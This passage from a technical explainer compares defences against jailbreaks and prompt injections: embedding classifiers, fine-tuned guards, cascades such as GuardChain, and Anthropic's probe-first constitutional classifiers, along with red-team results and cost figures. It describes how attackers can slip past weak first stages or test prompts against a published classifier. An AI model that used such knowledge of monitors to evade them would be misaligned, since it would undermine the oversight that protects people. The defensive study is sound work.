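The researchers compared five ways of using the original attacks and the variants:

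| Defence | What it does |
|---|---|
| Text patterns | A language model writes patterns that match the attacks but not a set of harmless prompts |
| Fine-tuned guard | Llama Guard 2 gets further training on the attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts |
| Logistic regression on embeddings | The classifier trains on MiniLM embeddings of about 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and 6,000 harmless prompts |
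| Guard with examples | Llama Guard 2 receives the five most similar known attacks along with each new prompt |
| Added reminder | A language model writes a safety reminder, which the system adds to similar prompts |

The tests of the defences used new attacks with the same strategies and attacks with altered versions of them, against GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. After one example per strategy, the fine-tuned guard reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% for the same strategies and by 93.6% for the altered ones.

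Logistic regression also reduced the attack success rate in both tests, but by less. After a single example, the fine-tuned guard and the text patterns reduced the success rate of the same strategies more than 15-fold. On altered attacks, logistic regression and the text patterns lost considerably more of their effectiveness than the fine-tuned guard did.

The generated variants also helped the fine-tuned guard more. Adding all of them cut its average attack success rate across both tests from 12% to about 1.3%. For logistic regression and the text patterns, the variants only cut the rate roughly in half. One likely reason is that logistic regression can only reweight the information already in the embeddings. If the encoder can't represent a coded request well, more examples won't help much.

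All five defences increased refusals of harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and the fine-tuned guard increased them least. But its harmless training prompts also came from WildChat, which Peng and colleagues acknowledge probably explains some of its success.

These results weaken the argument that a frozen encoder makes it easier to respond to new attacks. Logistic regression needs the same examples and generated variants as the fine-tuned guard, so it saves only the time for fine-tuning. It might be worthwhile as a temporary fix while a better guard is training.

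Rapid response also relies on someone noticing the attack. Peng and colleagues assume that a slower review can identify harmful answers after users have received them. They warn against relying on rapid response alone where a single answer could cause serious harm. They also didn't test it against attackers who know how the defence adapts and design their attacks accordingly.

Chang and colleagues later found that a system can collect its own examples. Whenever their answer check caught an attack that the prompt check had missed, the system stored the prompt for future comparisons. The store began empty, and the prompt check's detection rate rose from 3% to 80% after about 90 attack prompts. Detection became nearly perfect on several attacks built from fixed templates, but stayed much lower on two attacks in which a language model keeps rewriting the prompt.

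The system can learn only from attacks that the answer check catches. A separate test, run with the store already filled, used jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers. The answer check caught 16% of the jailbreaks that the prompt check had missed, so most of the missed attacks would never enter the store. Learning from a few examples can also cause false alarms, as it did with harmless encoded prompts in Akhi's experiment.

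### What the operator has to maintain

Prompts drift, or change over time, even if no one invents a new attack. A new feature for programmers, for example, might bring in many harmless prompts about passwords and exploits. The share of flagged prompts is easy to monitor, but an increase could mean either more attacks or more false alarms, so someone has to read a sample.

Missed attacks are much harder to find. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and the classifier catches 80% of those, only about one in 5,000 of the prompts it lets through is harmful, so reading random prompts is slow. Checking prompts that the classifier let through but the target model refused works better, although these don't include attacks that got past both. Peng and colleagues also recommend paying outsiders to report jailbreaks.

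Retraining can make a classifier worse at its earlier tasks. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* trained Mamba-130M first on hate speech, toxic language and personal data, and then on jailbreaks. During the second stage, its F1 for toxic language fell from 0.63 to 0.30. Logistic regression avoids this problem if the operator retrains it from scratch on all the old and new vectors. Its scores will still change, so the operator has to set the threshold again and repeat the old tests before replacing the previous version.

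Changing the encoder takes more work. The new encoder's vectors aren't comparable with the old ones, so the operator has to re-encode every training prompt, retrain the classifier and choose a new threshold. If the encoder is hosted, the provider may decide when it changes. An operator can detect an unannounced change by regularly encoding a few fixed prompts and comparing the results with stored vectors.

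#### Languages

Switching to an encoder that covers more languages also requires retraining the classifier. Reflex-Guard's encoder is an English model, and Ahmed and colleagues describe their Bengali results as preliminary. Translating prompts into English first would avoid retraining but add another model and more delay.

In either case, the operator needs test prompts in each language, because the overall false positive rate can be low even when the rate in one language is high. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts in most languages but 30% in a language that makes up 2% of traffic, the overall rate is only about 1.6%.

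#### Privacy

A local classifier keeps prompts on the operator's own machines. Ahmed and colleagues argue that this is especially important in health care, finance and law, where sending prompts to an outside moderation service may violate regulations. A local classifier also avoids the network delay, which they put at 100 to 300 ms. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* estimates 30 to 90 ms for a shared service.

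Checking prompts locally protects privacy much less if an outside company runs the target model, because that company receives every prompt the classifier lets through. Even with local checks, the operator still has to decide how long to keep prompts. Deleting them protects users but leaves the operator with no text to re-embed after changing the encoder and less material for investigating missed attacks.

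Chang and colleagues offer a mode that stores no prompts or answers. When their system learns from its mistakes, it keeps only summaries or embeddings, which they describe as anonymized. But anyone with the stored embeddings and the same encoder could test a guess about what a user wrote by encoding the guess and looking for a match. In their tests, GPT-4.1-mini processed the prompts on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI received them whether or not they were stored locally.

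Operators also have to protect the classifier. If an operator uses a published classifier unchanged, attackers can download the same one and try prompts on their own computers until one gets a low score. Ahmed and colleagues did not test against attackers who know the encoder or the classifier.

#### Text from tools and documents

An assistant that reads emails, web pages or the output of other software can receive a prompt injection long after the user's first message. The operator therefore has to check each new text before the target model receives it, which multiplies both the delay and the false alarms. Suppose an assistant reads 20 documents of 2,000 tokens each, split into 80 chunks of up to 512 tokens. Checking the chunks one after another, at 37.6 ms each, would take about three seconds. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless chunks, independently of each other, 55% of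 such tasks would have at least one false alarm.

The actual rate could be higher because ordinary documents differ from the prompts in most training sets. It was higher for business emails in Fomin's tests. Operators should therefore test documents separately and may need a different threshold for them. Datta and Rajasekar train their guards to score jailbreaks and prompt injections separately, so an operator could check documents for injections without blocking an email that merely quotes a jailbreak.

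## Sending doubtful prompts to stronger checks

An operator who can't afford to run a large guard on every prompt can run it on a few. In a cascade, a cheap check scores every prompt and passes some of them on to a costlier check. If the cheap check costs c₁ per prompt, the costlier one costs c₂, and the cheap check passes on a share f, the average cost per prompt is

c₁ + f × c₂.

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* estimates that WildGuard costs about $141 per million prompts and LightGBM on word counts costs $2.77. If LightGBM sent 5% of prompts to WildGuard, the two together would cost about $9.80 per million.

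### Which prompts to pass on

Some cascades send only prompts with uncertain scores to the stronger check. The lightweight classifier blocks prompts with high scores and lets through those with low scores. This saves the most compute, but the classifier still blocks harmless prompts that it scores high.

Other cascades send every prompt that the lightweight check flags to a stronger check, and only the stronger check can block a prompt. A false alarm in the lightweight check then adds a little compute and delay, so the operator can set a much lower threshold. In the earlier example of a million prompts, Reflex-Guard would flag 947 attacks and 53,900 harmless prompts. If a stronger guard then caught 95% of those attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of those harmless prompts, the system would stop 900 attacks and block 539 harmless prompts. In practice, the guard would probably make more mistakes,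 because the harmless prompts it received would be the ones that most resemble attacks.

Both kinds of cascade have the same limit. Suppose the cheap check blocks a share h of attacks, passes on a share u and lets through a share a, so that h + u + a = 1. If the stronger check catches a share r of the attacks it receives, the recall of the whole cascade is

h + u × r ≤ h + u = 1 − a.

When the cheap check sends everything it flags to the stronger check, h is 0, but the limit is still 1 − a. Attacks that the cheap check misses never reach the stronger one. The best random forest in Galinkin and Sablotny's study missed 81% of the jailbreaks in ToxicChat, so a cascade starting with that forest could catch at most 19% of them at the same threshold.

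### GuardChain

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* presents GuardChain, a cascade that sends only uncertain prompts to its last stage. Pattern rules first look for phrases typical of prompt injections and for fragments of system commands. LightGBM then scores the remaining prompts. It blocks those above 0.65, allows those below 0.35 and sends the rest to Mamba-130M for a decision.

On prompts from new sources, adding Mamba raised F1 only from 0.435 to 0.573:

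| Checks in use | Attacks caught (of 3,196) | Harmless prompts flagged (of 100) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | 1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Rules and LightGBM | 889 | 3 | 0.435 |
| Rules, LightGBM and Mamba | 1,286 | 7 | 0.573 |
| The same, plus Granite Guardian | 1,287 | 7 | 0.573 |
| Mamba alone | about 3,116 | about 41 | 0.981 |

Mamba received only about 670 of the 3,296 prompts, because LightGBM gave confidently low scores to most of the attacks it missed. Granite Guardian, an IBM guard with 2 billion parameters, checked the prompts that still had uncertain scores after Mamba and caught one more attack. Mamba's own result may be too high, since its training data may include some of these sources. The cascade flagged far fewer harmless prompts than Mamba alone.

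The researchers chose this design partly because a support vector machine and Mamba made mostly different errors on familiar prompts, which overlapped by only 23%. But in a cascade like this, Mamba can correct an error only if the lightweight classifier was unsure about that prompt.

A wider margin catches more of these errors. With a margin of 0.05 instead of 0.15, F1 on the new sources was 0.478. In a separate test on disguised text, widening the margin from 0.05 to 0.35 raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.82 for a support vector machine in front of Mamba. But it also raised the share of prompts sent to Mamba from 6% to 55%, which removed much of the reason for having a cascade.

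The researchers also trained a second LightGBM model to choose which prompts to pass on, using the first classifier's score and features such as prompt length. On familiar prompts, it passed on only 1.1% and had a slightly higher F1 than a fixed margin of 0.10. On disguised text, its F1 was 0.31, compared with 0.39 for the fixed margin and 0.35 for the first classifier alone. The second model had learned from familiar prompts when the first classifier was reliable, and those patterns didn't hold for disguised text.

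The margin also has to suit the classifier's threshold. For toxic language, LightGBM's best threshold was 0.15, so a margin of 0.15 covered every score from 0 to 0.30, and 99.5% of prompts went to the next stage.

#### Costs of the pattern rules

On familiar prompts, LightGBM alone had an F1 of 0.968. Running the pattern rules first lowered F1 to 0.909, and adding Mamba raised it only to 0.911. The rules alone determined the result for 1,051 of the 5,924 test prompts. If the rules can only block prompts, and LightGBM otherwise performed as it did alone, they must have blocked at least 400 harmless prompts, raising the share of harmless prompts blocked from 2.5% to at least 17%.

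This estimate is rough, because the LightGBM in the cascade doesn't quite match the one tested alone. On the new sources, the cascade caught 58 more attacks than LightGBM alone, and the rules account for only one of them. But the results on disguised text also suggest that the rules were at fault. The rules matched only about 4.5% of those prompts, and F1 fell by just 0.006. An operator should therefore measure the false positive rate of even the simplest first stage, since no later stage can undo its blocks.

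The researchers estimate that the full cascade costs $3.58 per million prompts on the new sources, compared with $6.80 for Mamba alone. They seem to have charged 79.7% of prompts at LightGBM's price and 20.3% at Mamba's. But the prompts that reach Mamba have already gone through LightGBM, so the price should be

2.77 + 0.203 × 6.80 = $4.15.

The cascade is still 39% cheaper than Mamba alone, but slower. It took 43 ms per prompt on average, compared with 24 ms for Mamba alone, because LightGBM on a CPU is slower than Mamba on a GPU.

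### Anthropic's first cascade

Anthropic's cascade sends everything the first stage flags to the next stage. The company's previous system, from 2025, used separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer. Scattered requests and disguised answers got past them, so in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with a single classifier fine-tuned from the small language model Claude Haiku 3.5. It checks the prompt, then keeps checking the prompt and answer together while the target model writes.

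The new classifier was harder to beat but needed 50% more compute than the old pair. The researchers therefore put a model about a third as expensive in front of a newer version of it. They set the first model's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. A later version uses an activation probe as the first stage. The four systems compare as follows:

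| System | Compute (previous system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts by testers | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and answer | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

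Only part of the first cascade's compute saving came from having two stages. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange (a prompt with its answer), the cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. Running the larger classifier on every exchange would use 2.3 times as much. The total saving was 5.4-fold, but Cunningham and colleagues attribute a factor of 3 to the updated larger classifier alone. By their figures, the second stage's lighter workload contributed a factor of about 1.8.

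The small classifier used 77% of the cascade's compute because it ran on all traffic. To save much more, Anthropic needed a first stage that used less compute.

### Cheap monitors inside the model

Anthropic had already tested some candidates in 2025, when Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared monitors that reuse the target model's own computations (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*). Like a front-line classifier, these monitors classify only the prompt. The researchers trained them on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. The tests used about 6,500 harmful prompts, including attacks by human testers and prompts disguised in ways that the training data didn't include. For comparison, they also trained separate language models of several sizes as classifiers.

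| Monitor | Extra compute (share of the target model's) | Detection about as good as |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1% | Worse than a separate model costing 0.6% |
| Probe with a running average | 0.1% | Separate models costing between 2% and 9% |
| Target model with its last layer retrained | 4.25% | A separate model costing 25% |

The costs of the three monitors are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the target model's architecture secret.

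The first two probes cost the same but differ in how they handle long prompts. Averaging over all tokens dilutes a short harmful passage, as it does in an encoder that pools by averaging. The better probe gives each token a score s and updates a running average,

Aₜ = 0.5 × sₜ + 0.5 × Aₜ₋₁,

then uses the highest value of A as the prompt's score. Suppose 20 tokens in a 500-token prompt each score 0.9 and the rest score 0.05. The plain average of the scores is 0.08, but if the 20 tokens are next to each other, the running average rises to almost 0.9.

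Using the running-average probe or the retrained layer as a first stage before the strongest classifier cut computation more than tenfold, with little loss of performance. At some settings, the two stages together did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues think this is because the stages made different errors, so the first stage removed more of the second's false alarms than of its correct detections.

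They warn that this advantage may disappear when attackers target the system. If an attacker can get the weak first stage to classify a prompt as harmless with high confidence, the prompt never reaches the stronger stage. The 2025 study didn't test this. Its human-written attacks came from people attacking a different system who didn't know about the probes.

### The probe-first system

In the January 2026 system, the probe uses activations from every layer of the target model and gives a new score after each token of the answer. Each training exchange has only one label, however, and a harmful exchange usually contains many harmless tokens. If the probe were trained to score all of them as harmful, it would learn to flag ordinary openings.

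Cunningham and colleagues therefore give each position t in an exchange a weight in the training loss,

wₜ = exp(zₜ) ÷ Σ exp(zₖ),

where z is the probe's raw score and the sum covers all positions k. For three positions with scores of −2, −2 and 3, the weights are 0.7%, 0.7% and 98.7%. In a harmful exchange, the probe can give the opening a low score with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, a single confident false alarm gets nearly all the weight. The researchers also average the raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger a flag.

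When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system runs a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two raw scores:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

A probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −1 give a combined score of 0.65, so the probe still influences the decision after it has passed an exchange to the classifier. The probe also makes the limit on cascades less severe, because it checks for an attack again with every token the model writes, while a check on the prompt alone runs only once.

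During the month-long trial with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, almost exactly the share of prompts that Reflex-Guard would flag in the earlier example. The whole system used about 29 times less compute than the system it replaced, and about 40 times less than the single classifier for prompt and answer, which was Anthropic's most compute-intensive version. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1% to the compute for running the model, compared with 23% for the classifiers Anthropic published in 2025.

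The improvement in refusal rate is also smaller than the reported drop from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% figure is for the 2025 classifiers as originally published, but Cunningham and colleagues' own version of that older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

#### What the testers found

Anthropic paid outside testers to look for a single method that would make the protected model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues count a method as a serious weakness if it gets the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

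The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the probe-first system and found one serious weakness. None of their methods answered all eight questions at that level of detail. This is strong evidence that the system is hard to beat, but weaker evidence that it is harder to beat than the earlier ones. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious weaknesses. If attempts were independent, testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time. At the first cascade's rate, the expected number is only 1.7, so the difference could easily be luck.

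Paid testing can also miss attacks. In the same kind of test on the first cascade, nobody found a method that got the model to answer all the questions in detail similar to an unprotected model's. Experts outside the programme later found one, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### An encoder or a probe as the first stage

Anthropic can use a probe because it runs its own models. An operator who rents the target model usually needs a separate encoder or guard for the first stage.

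Probes and separate encoders both need little computation, so compute is not a strong reason to choose one over the other. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a 4-billion-parameter guard model needs about 8 billion. A separate encoder needs more computation than a probe, but one with 33 million parameters still needs only roughly 0.5% of what a 7-billion-parameter target model needs to process the same prompt.

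The encoder's main advantage is that it can stop a prompt before the target model runs. This saves very little compute if only one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, but it matters if the operator doesn't want certain prompts to reach an outside provider. In a cascade, the operator would have to hold flagged prompts until the stronger check finishes, while the rest go straight to the target model.

A probe can't stop a prompt that early, but it benefits from the model's much greater ability to interpret disguised text. Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because attackers can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. But the 2025 study warned that probes might hold up less well than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because they are part of the model being attacked.

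Much less evidence supports using an encoder in this role. People spent months trying to beat Anthropic's first stages, whereas published tests of shallow classifiers on embeddings mostly use fixed collections of prompts. In Akinrele and Gowda's test on new sources, logistic regression on embeddings flagged 41% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones. A cascade that passed about as much traffic to its stronger check as Anthropic's did could therefore have stopped at most 41% of those harmful prompts.

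### What laboratories use in late 2026

OpenAI has described a different kind of first stage. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier only determines whether a text is about biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute examines the texts that are. An embedding classifier might do well at the first task, because general-purpose encoders group texts by topic. But the second stage would have to check every harmless question on the topic, and a prompt that disguises its topic could still get through.

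Anthropic still uses a probe as the first check in Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking skills that it released in June 2026. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the cybersecurity safeguards first screen the model's internal activations, and a separate classifier then makes the final decision on anything flagged. As in Anthropic's published research, the shallow classifier works on activations rather than on embeddings from a separate encoder, and it doesn't make the final decision alone.

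A system can send a flagged request to another model instead of refusing it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), requests about cybersecurity, about biology and chemistry, or aimed at copying the model's abilities went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user was notified. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) adds a fourth category, work that would speed up the development of frontier AI. It also reports that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests of hacking ability because the classifiers kept sending the tasks to Opus 4.8.

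A false alarm does less harm when the operator sends the prompt to a weaker model instead of blocking it, so the operator can accept more false alarms. If a missed attack is three times as bad as a wrong block, the best threshold for blocking is 0.25, given calibrated scores. If sending a harmless request to a weaker model is only a fifth as bad as blocking it, the threshold falls to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 3), or about 0.06. This assumes that the weaker model can't give an attacker much help.

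Anthropic accepted many false alarms. At launch, the safeguards triggered in slightly under 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so this rate isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of queries in the earlier trial, which also covered fewer topics. Some triggers were plainly mistakes. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model.

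In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier, generated new training data from them and retrained it. These changes reduced switches on biology requests by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Virology, toxicology and molecule design still triggered the classifier, because the same work can lead to a medicine or a weapon. For Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for cybersecurity but reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch.

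Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks run on every request to Fable 5 and 5.1 and cover not only the user's latest message but everything the model reads, such as files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. They can block a request before the model answers or partway through the answer. Biology requests now go to Claude Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Those models have their own safety checks, which can also block the request.
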